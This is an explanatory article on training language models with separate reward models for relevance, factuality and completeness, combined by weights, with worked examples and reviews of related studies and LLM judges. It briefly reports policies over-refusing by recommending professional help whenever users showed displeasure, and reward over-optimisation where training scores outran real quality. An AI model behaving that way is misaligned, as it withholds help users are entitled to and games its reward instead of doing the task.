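# Training language models with separate reward models for separate types of error, and adjusting behaviour by weighting them

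## Why score an answer for several kinds of error instead of once overall?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training on a very large body of text makes it good at continuing a passage, and developers then fine-tune it to give useful answers. Much of that fine-tuning depends on a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a score, which should be higher for better answers. Developers commonly use one reward model to score the whole answer. They can also build several, each of which detects one *error type*, such as false statements, irrelevant text or missing information. To combine the scores for training, they multiply each by a number, its *weight*, and add the results. Different weights should produce models that behave differently. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues,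 2023) describes this approach under the name Fine-Grained RLHF.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with a language model, called the *policy*, that can already answer questions to some degree. Researchers sample two or more answers from it for each prompt in a large set, and people read the answers side by side and choose the one they prefer. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that comparisons avoid the inconsistency of numerical ratings. One person may give an answer seven out of ten and another may give it five, even when both would choose it over the alternative.

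The next step is to fit the reward model to these choices. The reward model is usually itself a language model, with its last layer swapped for one that returns a single number *r*. The difference between two scores gives a predicted probability that people will prefer answer A to answer B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Fitting adjusts the reward model so that it assigns high probability to the choices people made. It does this by minimising the *pairwise loss*, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the human choice. If both answers have the same score, the predicted probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer leads by 2 points, the probability rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If it trails by 2 points, the loss is 2.13, which produces a large correction. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding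 10 to every score would change nothing, and a score is meaningful only in comparison with another score. A reward model of this kind supplies an *overall preference reward*, one number for everything that people liked or disliked about an answer.

The policy then writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters. *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of Lambert's book on RLHF, reduces this adjustment to the direction in which the parameters must move to make a piece of text more likely, multiplied by a number for how good the text was. That number is usually the *advantage*, which measures how much better an output scored than expected. A positive advantage makes the text more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

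An answer's advantage measures how much better it scored than expected, and the two best-known algorithms estimate the expected score differently. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains an additional network, the value model, to estimate at each point in a half-written answer how much reward is still to come. This takes a lot of computation, because the value model is often a large language model itself. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for a mathematics model, has no value model. Instead, it samples a group of answers to the same question and uses the group's scores as the baseline, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives a version of the formula that subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score and divides the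 result by the group's standard deviation. Four answers with scores of 1, 2, 2 and 3 would get advantages of about −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage.

One more part of the method guards against a weakness of reward models, which are reliable only on text similar to the text they were fitted on. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested this weakness at Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They split their comparisons in half, fitted a separate reward model to each half, then trained a policy against one model and checked it with the other. The two models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave higher scores than the independent one, which suggests that part of the gain was no longer real, a problem called *over-optimisation*.

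The usual precaution is the *KL penalty*, named after Kullback and Leibler's measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For each token, the algorithm divides the probability the policy now gives it by the probability the original model gave it, takes the logarithm, multiplies by a strength β, and subtracts the result from the reward. If the original model gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the policy gives it 0.4, the deduction is β times 0.69. According to *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), one purpose is to keep the policy's text close to the text the reward model was trained on. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, also presents the penalty as a way to limit over-optimisation. How much it helps varies, though. Bai and colleagues set β to just 0.001 and suspected the penalty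 was unnecessary.

### What a single score leaves out

Suppose somebody asks why leaves change colour in autumn, and why some autumns are brighter than others. A model replies:

> Leaves look green in summer because they are full of chlorophyll. As the days shorten, trees stop replacing it, and yellow pigments that were in the leaf all along show through. The reds come from iron that the roots take up in cold weather. Maples turn especially red, and people boil their sap down for syrup.

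The sentence about iron is false, since leaves make their red pigments themselves. The clause about syrup is irrelevant, and the reply doesn't answer the second half of the question. An overall reward model might score this reply at −0.4, but it might give the same score to a reply that contains no errors and stops after the first sentence. Nobody can tell from the score alone which fault lowered it or where in the text that fault is.

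The training algorithm also has only the single score to learn from. In ordinary RLHF, as Wu and colleagues point out, the reward comes at the last token of the answer and is zero at every earlier token. Under GRPO, a below-average score then makes the correct sentence about chlorophyll less likely along with the false one about iron. PPO can do somewhat better, but only once its value model has been trained on enough answers to predict that a sentence like the one about iron tends to precede a low score. A single score can still be useful. Correct sentences also appear in answers that score well, so the undeserved penalties partly cancel out, though only over many samples.

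The difficulty starts even earlier, when people compare answers. A rater choosing between an answer with a false sentence and one that omits half the explanation has to decide how bad a falsehood is relative to an omission. Raters will decide this differently, and the recorded choice does not include their reasons. Wu and colleagues found that their annotators agreed more often about individual kinds of fault than about which of two answers was better overall. The reward models they fitted show a similar gap. The overall preference model predicted the human choice in 57.2% of pairs, where chance would give 50%, while a model that judged only completeness got 70.9% of its pairs right. The two figures come from different sets of comparisons, so they are not a controlled test, but a preference model with 57.2% accuracy is a poor basis for training.

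A single score also lets one quality make up for the lack of another. Bai and colleagues tested their reward model on a question about how American presidential elections work. It scored a fluent explanation with wrong numbers much higher than a better reply that admitted to not knowing. This may be partly because researchers had written the fluent explanation by hand, while the reward model had been trained only on machine-written answers. Even so, polish and detail could outweigh accuracy when all three feed into the same number.

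### Scoring more often and scoring by error type

Fine-Grained RLHF makes two changes, either of which is possible without the other. First, it increases the *density* of rewards, meaning how often they arrive within an answer, by splitting the answer into segments, such as sentences, and scoring each one. This helps locate faults. Second, it gives each error type its own reward model, which helps identify the kind of fault.

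Wu and colleagues tested the effect of more frequent rewards by itself, on the task of making a model's output less toxic. They scored only one type of error, using Perspective, an existing toxicity detector that returns a value between 0 and 1. In the ordinary version of the training, the model received a single reward at the end, equal to 1 minus the toxicity of the complete text. In the dense version, it received a reward after each sentence, equal to the toxicity of the text before that sentence was added minus the toxicity with it included. A sentence that raised toxicity from 0.1 to 0.5 therefore earned −0.4.

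The comparison is clean because the sentence rewards sum to the toxicity at the start minus the toxicity at the end. Each intermediate toxicity value is added once and subtracted once, so they all cancel. For any given prompt, this total differs from the ordinary reward only by a constant, so the two versions rewarded the same outcome and differed only in when they gave the reward.

Rewarding each sentence reduced toxicity more than giving one reward at the end. The toxicity of the worst of four samples, averaged over prompts, was 0.192 for GPT-2 before this training, 0.130 after training with one reward at the end, and 0.081 after training with a reward per sentence. Per-sentence rewards also reduced toxicity in fewer training steps and left the text about as fluent as before, whereas the single reward made it somewhat less fluent. The experiment was small by present standards, using a model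 from 2019 and outputs of at most 48 tokens. Perspective was used both to provide the reward and to measure the results, so part of the improvement may be specific to that detector. Denser scoring also requires another call to the scorer for every extra segment.

Higher density does not suit every error type. In the reply about leaves, the false sentence and the syrup clause each have a position where a reward model can mark them. The missing explanation of why some autumns are brighter has no position, and a reader can detect the omission only by looking at the whole answer. In their question-answering experiments, Wu and colleagues therefore scored relevance for each sub-sentence, factual accuracy for each sentence and completeness once for the whole answer.

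### Two forerunners from 2022

The idea of scoring qualities separately is older than Fine-Grained RLHF. Two projects from 2022 helped develop it, though their models are now outdated.

Bai and colleagues wanted an assistant that was both helpful and harmless, and they collected separate comparisons for each. Some raters asked for ordinary help and picked the more helpful of two replies. Others tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. A reward model fitted to only one set of comparisons did much worse than chance on the other. A model that had merely learned nothing about the other quality would be right half the time, so these models were systematically scoring the wrong reply higher.

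An answer can be better in one respect and worse in another. *Safe RLHF* (2023), whose annotators ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, includes a question about how to become a serial killer. A more complete and better organised reply to that question is both more helpful and more harmful.

Bai and colleagues fitted one reward model to a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. In an early phase, many of their policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed the slightest displeasure. They explained that a high harmlessness score is easy to get, since a refusal is enough, while helpfulness takes skill. Training had pushed harmlessness too far and helpfulness not far enough. They partly fixed this by using more helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. Because their reward model gave a single score, they had no separate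 harmlessness reward whose weight they could lower.

Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted less in the larger model. When the researchers made harmlessness count ten times as much in fitting the reward model, accuracy on helpfulness dropped by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion. Adding comparisons of summaries to the training mixture did not reduce accuracy on either quality, so separate goals do not necessarily conflict.

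Where goals do conflict, the best available trade-offs form the *Pareto front*, the set of outcomes in which no score can rise without another falling. A model that refuses everything may lie on the front, as may one that answers everything, with more balanced models between them. A model that is both less helpful and less harmless than some available alternative lies behind the front, and there is no reason to choose it. The front depends on the method, and a better method can move it. Anthropic (2023) claimed such a gain for Constitutional AI, which trains a model with a written list of principles. Raters judged its models both more helpful and more harmless than those from standard RLHF.

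Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, went further in separating types of error. They built Sparrow, a dialogue system based on DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, and wrote 23 rules for it, such as "Do not offer financial advice". One reward model scored replies by people's preferences, and another estimated the probability that Sparrow had broken a given rule.

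In the Sparrow study, raters judged the same conversations against specific harm rules and against a single rule not to say anything harmful. They agreed more on whether Sparrow had broken any specific rule (0.53) than on whether it had broken the general one (0.37), on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A classifier that considered each rule in turn also detected violations better than one that gave a single verdict of safe or unsafe, scoring 0.85 against 0.77 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5. With half the training data, the gap widened to 0.81 against 0.69. But in at least 19 of 566 conversations where raters probed for harm in general, they found harms that no specific rule covered. Any list of error types will have such gaps, which is a good reason to keep some overall judgement alongside it.

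For training, though, Glaese and colleagues combined the scores into a single reward, given at the end of each utterance. They put the preference score and the rule scores on a common scale, averaged the rule scores, and added that average to the preference score. This is a simple case of a *weighted sum*, with equal weights on preference and on the rules as a whole.

Weighting the scores unequally can reverse a ranking. Suppose one answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for completeness, and another scores 0.6 and 0.9. The second ranks higher, by 1.5 to 1.3, if both weights are 1. Doubling the weight on accuracy puts the first ahead, by 2.2 to 2.1.

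Training Sparrow on the preference score alone made people like its replies much more but also made it break more rules. Adding the rule score reduced violations, as did adding hostile conversations to the training material. Doing both gave the fewest violations, and people still clearly preferred the replies to those of the untrained model. The finished system, which also picked the best of eight candidate replies, broke the rule under test in 8% of the conversations where raters tried to make it do so. However, each reward applied to a whole reply, so an insult in the second sentence lowered the reward without showing which sentence was at fault. The balance between preference and rules was also fixed throughout training, and Glaese and colleagues thought it should eventually be possible to set it when the model is in use.

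## How is a reward model built for one type of error?

A reward model for one type of error learns from answers in which someone has marked that error. Wu and colleagues built three such models for question answering and documented the whole process, including the annotators' instructions. Their models are small by today's standards, and language models now do much of the marking. But developers still have to decide what counts as an error and which stretch of text to label.

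### Marking the errors

The questions come from ASQA, a dataset of ambiguous factual questions. One of them is "Who was the prime minister of Canada in 1920?" Arthur Meighen succeeded Robert Borden that July, so a complete answer names both. Wu and colleagues paired each question with Wikipedia passages containing the relevant information, which made the task reading comprehension. The human-written answers average about 65 words. The resulting dataset, QA-Feedback, has 3,853 training questions, 500 development questions for comparing versions of a model, and 948 test questions.

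The researchers first fine-tuned T5-large, an older Google language model, on human-written answers to 1,000 of the training questions. They used this starting policy to answer the other 2,853 training questions and the 500 development questions, and annotators marked the errors in one answer to each question. The reward models therefore learned from the kind of text they would later score. To find careful annotators, the researchers set a qualification test on Amazon's crowdwork site Mechanical Turk, reviewed about 70 submissions and picked 15 people.

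An annotator highlighted the shortest stretch of text that contained each fault and labelled it irrelevant, repetitive, incoherent, inconsistent with the passages or unverifiable from them. The annotator also listed any missing information, citing the passage sentence that contained it, and then corrected every fault with as few changes to the answer as possible. Wu and colleagues merged the five labels into two error types, depending on whether an annotator needs the passages to detect the fault. Irrelevance, repetition and incoherence became the relevance type, and inconsistent and unverifiable statements became the factual type. Missing information was a third type.

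A factual error here is a statement that the passages contradict or do not support, so a true statement counts as an error if no passage mentions it, unless it is common sense. To judge relevance, annotators could see a reference answer that a person had written for ASQA, and they treated background information as relevant only if the reference also used it. Wu and colleagues showed annotators the reference so that the comparison with models trained on such answers would be fair, and they think other projects could do without it.

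Each stretch of text could have only one label, and irrelevance took priority. If the reply about autumn leaves had claimed that people make syrup by boiling maple bark, which is both irrelevant and false, an annotator would have marked the claim irrelevant without checking whether it was true. Of all the marked stretches, 76% had relevance errors and 24% had factual errors, but the factual share would have been larger if irrelevance had not taken priority. Annotators found 75% of the answers incomplete. Of the passage sentences they cited for missing information, 31% contained part of the direct answer, and the rest contained background.

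Two annotators independently marked 300 of the answers. They rarely highlighted exactly the same words, but they usually agreed on whether a segment contained an error. They agreed on relevance for 83% of sub-sentences, on facts for 92% of sentences, and on completeness for 85% of answers. Wu and colleagues chose the segment for each reward model based on this agreement.

These percentages include agreement by chance. If two people each called 75% of answers incomplete at random, they would agree on 62.5% of them. For relevance, where about half the sub-sentences had an error, chance agreement would be about 50%. The annotators agreed much more often than they would have by chance on both, but their labels still contain much disagreement that no reward model can learn to predict.

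### From marks to reward models

All three reward models start from Longformer-base, a small network that reads long texts but does not write.

The relevance model takes the question and the answer as input, without the passages. Software splits the answer into sentences, splits those at commas and semicolons, and puts a separator token before each resulting sub-sentence. At each separator, the model predicts whether the sub-sentence that follows has an error. For training, a sub-sentence is labelled "has error" if it overlaps any stretch that an annotator marked with a relevance error. Wu and colleagues ignored marked stretches shorter than five words, which usually carried little information or came from overly strict annotators. This left 7,379 sub-sentences with an error and 8,059 without.

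Training uses a classification loss, which penalises the model for giving the correct label a low probability. When the model scores an answer, it gives each sub-sentence +1 if it predicts no error and −1 if it predicts one. The score doesn't reflect the model's confidence, so a sub-sentence with a 51% predicted probability of being free of errors gets the same +1 as one with 99%.

The factuality model works the same way, except that it scores whole sentences and its input includes the passages, which are needed to check the answer. Its training labels also need more care, because annotators did not check irrelevant text for factual errors. The sentence about maples has no factual mark in either version, but it is false in the version with the bark. Counting it as a "no error" example would train the model to accept a false statement. Wu and colleagues therefore left sentences with only a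 relevance error out of the loss. A sentence with a factual mark counted as an error, whatever else it contained. This gave 1,600 sentences with an error and 3,411 without.

Leaving those sentences out avoids wrong labels, but it also means the factuality model is trained on almost no irrelevant sentences. During reinforcement learning, the model still scores every sentence the policy writes, including irrelevant ones.

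Completeness needs another approach. A simple yes-or-no label would say little, since three-quarters of the answers were incomplete. Wu and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that comparisons are more reliable than error labels for judging a whole text. They did not ask people to make these comparisons, however. They derived them from the corrected answers, as Wu and colleagues explain in their appendix:

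1. For each sub-sentence of the corrected answer, find the passage sentence whose wording overlaps most with it. Call the resulting set of passage sentences *S*.
2. Sample four new answers to the question from the starting policy, and find the matching passage sentences for each in the same way. Call the set for one such answer *S′*.
3. Give each sampled answer *y* the share of *S* that it covers:

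$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{|S' \cap S|}{|S|}$$

4. Pair up the sampled answers, discard ties, and treat the answer with the higher score in each pair as the more complete one.

Suppose the corrected answer about Canada draws on two passage sentences, one about Borden's term and one about Meighen's. A sampled answer that covers both sentences scores 1, and one that covers only the sentence about Borden scores 0.5, so the pair trains the reward model to prefer the first. Matching by wording works here because the policy mostly copies from the passages. When the researchers checked 50 matches by hand, over 90% were correct.

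Four samples per question make six pairs, or about 17,000 pairs in all, of which 6,821 remained for training. The reward model takes the question, the passages and the whole answer, and learns from these pairs with the same pairwise loss as an overall preference model. It outputs one number with no upper or lower limit. The formula scores only coverage and deducts nothing for extra material, so an answer that copied every passage in full would score 1.

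With perfect detectors, the reply about autumn leaves would receive the following rewards, assuming the passages support everything in it except the claim about iron.

| Sub-sentence | Relevance | Factuality, at the end of each sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves look green in summer because they are full of chlorophyll. | +1 | +1 |
| As the days shorten, | +1 | |
| trees stop replacing it, | +1 | |
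| and yellow pigments that were in the leaf all along show through. | +1 | +1 |
| The reds come from iron that the roots take up in cold weather. | +1 | −1 |
| Maples turn especially red, | +1 | |
| and people boil their sap down for syrup. | −1 | +1 |

The reply would also receive a single completeness score at the end, and a reply that explained why some autumns are brighter would score higher.

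### Accuracy and cost

On answers to the development questions, the relevance model correctly classified only 69.6% of sub-sentences, and the factuality model only 77.8% of sentences. The factuality model's accuracy is higher partly because its examples were less evenly split between error and no error. About 68% of its training sentences had no error, so always predicting "no error" would be right about 68% of the time on a similar mix. The same approach would be right only about 52% of the time for relevance. The two models have almost the same F1 score, which combines the share of real errors a model finds with the share of its flagged errors that are real. The relevance model scores 68.5 and the factuality model 67.5.

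Wu and colleagues examined 20 sub-sentences on which the relevance model disagreed with the annotators, and all 20 contained background information. The model had either penalised background that the annotators accepted or accepted background that they had marked as irrelevant. It rarely penalised a direct answer. The definition of relevance probably explains much of this. Annotators could see which background details the reference answer included. The model has to predict one writer's choices from only the question and the answer being scored, without the reference or the passages.

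The factuality model's mistakes often involved sentences that paraphrased the passages instead of copying from them. If most of these were false alarms, training against this model would push the policy towards copying. The model did better on direct answers, which contained more than 80% of the factual errors. These errors were typically invented details or names taken at random from a passage, and the model caught more than 80% of them.

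The completeness model was 70.9% accurate on pairs, compared with 57.2% for the overall preference model, although the latter used the same kind of network and had more than twice as many training pairs (14,981). But the preference model's task was different and arguably harder. A formula ranks the answers in a completeness pair by one quality, whereas one person ranks the answers in a preference pair by weighing every fault. The gap suggests that overall preferences are hard to learn from a few thousand questions.

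Marking errors and collecting preferences each took about six minutes and cost about $1.65 per question, or roughly $5,500 for the 3,353 marked answers. Wu and colleagues note on their project page that writing an answer from scratch takes about 15 minutes. The equal cost depends on how they set up the two tasks. In six minutes, an annotator either marked and corrected one answer or compared four answers in all six possible pairs. A project that asked for only one comparison per question would presumably pay less for its preferences. Each new task also needs its own error types and instructions, and the six minutes do not include the work of developing them.

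### Replacing the annotators

Annotation takes less work if people label whole answers instead of individual sentences. *FRACTAL* derives sentence labels from whole-answer labels using multiple instance learning. In its simplest form, this method assumes that a faulty answer contains at least one faulty sentence, and it compares many answers to find which sentences are likely to be faulty. A model can also be trained to mark the errors. *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering* (2024) started from human marks for five error types and trained a model to identify the sentences where an answer is incomplete, without any reference text. Omissions can therefore have an approximate position if somebody marks where the missing information belongs.

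By 2025 and 2026, researchers were often using a general language model as the judge, with no special training for the error type. The judge receives an answer and a written criterion and returns a verdict. A set of these criteria is called a *rubric*, and can include one for each fault. For the question about leaves, one criterion might be that the reply explains why some autumns are brighter than others. The judge can then check for that omission with a yes-or-no question, so no sampled pairs are needed. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) favours yes-or-no verdicts because people can label them consistently, whereas a graded scale has to be designed and leaves more room for subjective judgement. Explicit criteria are also meant to make the judge more reliable. *CDRRM* (2026) notes that without them, judges are sensitive to the length and position of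 an answer and may give different verdicts when asked again.

When the criteria are clear, judges can agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in AI models, had six people check 90 model responses, each for one specific violation. The judge agreed with them 86.7% of the time, and they agreed with one another 88.9% of the time. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) checked the judge it used during training, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, on 664 rubric items. The judge agreed with human annotators on 89.3% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was 0.76. The annotators were two of the paper's authors, so outside annotators might have agreed less.

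LLM judges do worse when the criterion is subjective. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five LLM judges and three people rated the same answers to questions about culture. On a verifiable criterion, the correlation between judges and people was 0.418, or 88% of the correlation between one person and another (0.474). On two subjective criteria, it was 58% and 66% of the correlation between people. Because people agreed only moderately even on the verifiable criterion, a judge that matched them would still be a noisy source of reward.

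Judges can also make one kind of mistake more often than another. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared three judges with expert annotators. When the experts said an output violated a criterion, the judges agreed in 89–98% of cases. They agreed less often when the experts said a criterion was satisfied, probably because the judges were stricter about partial fulfilment. Rewards based on such judgements would seldom leave a fault unpenalised but would sometimes penalise acceptable work. The best judge, GPT-5-Thinking, matched the experts' majority view of which of two outputs was better overall in 75.3% of cases, with a kappa of only 0.44.

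Averages like these don't show how badly judges can do on difficult items. In *RubricEval*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 3,486 judgements on whether a response met a single criterion taken from its instructions. They first had four strong judge models assess the whole list of criteria at once, and kept only the criteria on which the judges disagreed. The four then assessed each of these criteria separately. If they now agreed, the criterion went into the easy set. If they still disagreed, two more models reviewed their reasoning, and the criterion went into the hard set if those two reached the same verdict.

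The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on satisfied criteria and on violated ones, so guessing gives 50%. GPT-4o, long a common choice of judge, scored 84.4% on the easy set and 56.0% on the hard set. On the hard set, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.7%, GPT-5.1 scored 72.3% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.0%. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 84.8%, but it had helped produce the labels, which probably raised its score. The labels matched human verdicts in only 85% of a sample of 160, so Gemini 3 Pro's score may be close to the highest that this test can meaningfully measure.

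Because Pan and colleagues discarded every criterion on which the judges agreed from the start, their figures understate accuracy on ordinary material. Two small judges, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, scored only about 65% on the easy set. These results still matter for training, where a judge may have to assess many answers and a large one is expensive to run.

Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In a preliminary test by Pan and colleagues, a unanimous verdict from four judges matched the human label 96.6% of the time, whereas a majority vote on disputed items was right only 69.5% of the time. Agreement is less reassuring on subjective criteria, where the judges in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* agreed with one another more than with people. A single judge's consistency is not very reassuring either. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites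 a study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable verdicts that correlated only weakly with human ratings. It also cites evidence that judges favour their own text and familiar text, which could distort training if the judge and the policy come from the same model family.

Locating an error remains harder than detecting it. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had language models highlight errors in translations and in texts written from data, as well as propaganda techniques in news articles. The models agreed only moderately with human annotators, though they made mistakes at a similar rate to skilled crowdworkers and cost much less. Removing the detailed instructions reduced the overlap between Llama 3.3's error marks and the researchers' own, measured by F1, from 0.20 to 0.11.

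People find it hard to agree on exact positions too. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), the overlap between two people's marks on longer summaries was 0.20 when the error type also had to match, and 0.34 when it did not. Between one of those people and the model Gemma 3, it was only 0.07 and 0.16. Agreement is easier on larger units. The judge in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* chose the same reasoning step as the human annotators for 80.7% of the items where both named one. Wu and colleagues' annotators also agreed on segments but not on exact words.

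For factual errors, software can also look for evidence. An early method generated questions from a text, answered them from the source and compared those answers with the text's. *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization* (2022) found that a generated question can inherit an error from the text under test, especially if the question is long. To check the words "the roots" in the reply about leaves, a program might ask, "What takes up the iron that turns leaves red?" The iron is fictitious, so the source has no answer, and the program may mark the wrong words as the error. Newer claim checkers split an answer into separate claims and look for evidence for each. The share of claims that the evidence supports, called the answer's *factual precision*, can also serve as a reward in training.

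### When finer feedback does not help

More detailed labels do not guarantee a better reward model. Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, tested this on about 5,000 machine-generated images, each with satisfaction ratings from nine people. They trained one reward model directly on the average rating. Others first predicted up to 12 attributes, such as whether the image was distorted or matched the objects in the prompt, and combined these into an overall score. The model trained directly on the average rating predicted people's ratings of new images better. When people compared images selected by the two kinds of model, they preferred that model's choice in 25.6% of votes and the attribute-based model's in 24.9%, and were unsure in the rest.

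The problem may have been that Collins and colleagues did not know which attributes people cared about, so they ran a second experiment where they did. They replaced the human ratings with a fixed rule that classed an image as good or bad according to whether it was photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. This time, reward models that learned these three attributes separately did better than one that learned only the good-or-bad label. Adding further attributes made little difference, but leaving out the three that mattered made the results much worse.

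In the human comparisons, an overall judgement of a pair of images took 52.7 seconds on average, while the eight separate judgements of image quality took about 186 seconds in total. Detailed feedback therefore took about three and a half times as long per pair, whereas in Wu and colleagues' work both kinds of feedback took the same time per question.

The result for images only partly carries over to text. AI models produced the attribute labels, which may not have matched what people would have said. The reward models also combined the attributes in a very simple way, and Collins and colleagues suggest that a different design might have done better. Their first experiment measured success by how well a reward model predicted overall satisfaction, which is what the simpler model had learned from. A developer who wants to adjust relevance and accuracy independently needs a separate score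 for each, even if the two together predict overall satisfaction no better than a single score.

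## How are the separate scores combined into one training signal?

PPO needs one reward for each token, but the three reward models score segments of different lengths. Wu and colleagues multiply each score by its model's weight and assign the result to the last token of the scored segment. They then subtract the KL penalty at every token.

### The reward at each token

Written out in full, the reward for token number *t* is

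$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{L_k} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log\frac{P_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{P_{\text{init}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

- *K* is the number of reward models, here three, and *k* stands for any one of them.
- *L<sub>k</sub>* is the number of segments that reward model *k* scores in the answer, and *j* stands for one of these segments.
- *T<sub>j</sub><sup>k</sup>* is the position of the segment's last token. The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 at that token and 0 at all others, so each score counts exactly once.
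- *R<sub>k</sub>(x, y, j)* is the segment's score, given the prompt *x* and the complete answer *y*, and *w<sub>k</sub>* is the weight of that reward model.
- *P<sub>θ</sub>* is the probability the policy now gives to the token *a<sub>t</sub>* after the preceding text *s<sub>t</sub>*, and *P*<sub>init</sub> is the probability the starting policy gave it. β is the strength of the KL penalty.

Most tokens do not end a segment, so the KL penalty is their only reward. The last token of the answer ends a sub-sentence, a sentence and the answer itself, so it receives a score from all three reward models.

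Wu and colleagues illustrate the method with the question of whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The model's answer starts with a false sentence, "It takes longer for water to boil at high altitudes." It then gives as the reason that water boils at a lower temperature there, which is true but would make boiling quicker. With the weights already applied, the rewards are:

| | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Sum |
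|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence (false) | +0.3 | −0.5 | | −0.2 |
| Second sentence (true) | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | +1.1 |

The total is 0.9, excluding the KL penalty. These numbers match the default weights of 0.3 for relevance and 0.5 for factuality, each multiplied by +1 or −1, and 0.3 for completeness, multiplied by a score of 1.

The sign of the total means little by itself, because PPO compares rewards with the value model's predictions. Here the total is positive even though the answer is wrong, while the overall preference reward in the same illustration is −0.35. If the answer's first sentence had been true, the total would have been 1.9.

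The weights also determine how much the reward models count relative to the KL penalty. At β = 0.3, the value Wu and colleagues used for question answering, doubling a token's probability lowers the reward by 0.21, while a clean sub-sentence adds 0.3. If a developer doubled all three weights and β, every reward would double and the ranking of policies would stay the same. Doubling only the three weights would keep the balance between error types but let the policy move further from its starting point.

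### From rewards to an updated policy

Training repeats the following steps:

1. The policy writes answers to a batch of questions.
2. The three reward models score the finished answers, and the formula turns their scores into a reward for each token.
3. The algorithm calculates each token's advantage from the value model's estimates of the reward still to come.
4. The algorithm uses the advantages to update the policy several times with the same answers, but *clipping* removes the incentive to move a token's probability too far from its value when the policy wrote the answer.
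5. The algorithm also adjusts the value model so that its estimates come closer to the rewards that actually arrived.

The reward models do not change during training. Wu and colleagues trained on about 80,000 sampled answers, which took around 15 hours on two GPUs. Using three reward models instead of one added about 1% to the training time.

The advantage in step 3 is

$$A_t=\sum_{t'=t}^{T}(\gamma\lambda)^{t'-t}\,\big(r_{t'}+\gamma V(s_{t'+1})-V(s_{t'})\big)$$

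where *V* is the value model's estimate. The part in large brackets measures the surprise at one token: the reward that arrived, plus the reward now expected, minus the reward expected before. The factors γ and λ are at most 1 and give less weight to surprises further ahead. Wu and colleagues set λ to 0.95.

In the answer about boiling water, this puts the penalty near the error. Suppose that γ is 1, that every word and full stop is one token, and that the value model predicts an answer without errors until it reaches the first full stop. Just before that full stop, it predicts a total reward of 1.9. The reward at the full stop is −0.2, and the value model now predicts another 1.1, so the surprise is −0.2 + 1.1 − 1.9 = −1.0. The word "longer" comes eight tokens earlier, so its advantage is −1.0 × 0.95⁸, or about −0.66. The rewards in the second sentence match the predictions, so its tokens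 have an advantage of zero.

A better value model would lower its estimate at the word "longer", so the prediction error would fall there. If the only reward came at the end, a value model that failed to detect the false claim would have its prediction error at the last full stop. Because the penalty fades with distance from that point, the true second sentence would receive more of it than the false first one.

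### Why a weight is not a share of influence

With weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3, factuality might seem to have the most influence. However, the formula applies a weight once per segment, and an answer usually has more sub-sentences than sentences. Wu and colleagues do not calculate the effect of this, but it follows from their formula. Suppose a reward model scores *n* segments and judges a share *p* of them clean. Each clean segment gets +1 and each of the others gets −1, so before discounting, the reward model contributes

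$$w \times n \times (2p-1)$$

In an answer with ten sub-sentences and four sentences, all judged clean, relevance contributes 0.3 × 10 = 3.0 and factuality contributes 0.5 × 4 = 2.0. Relevance can thus add more than factuality despite its lower weight. Completeness counts only once, so raising its score by a full point adds 0.3, the same as one more clean sub-sentence. In an answer twice as long, relevance could contribute 6.0 and factuality 4.0, but completeness would still count once. The same weights can therefore balance the three rewards differently on a task that needs longer answers.

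The answers in the experiment were shorter than this example. The 2,853 answers used to train the relevance model contained 15,438 sub-sentences, or about 5.4 each, so relevance could add at most about 1.6 to a typical answer's reward. Factuality could add that much only in answers with at least four sentences.

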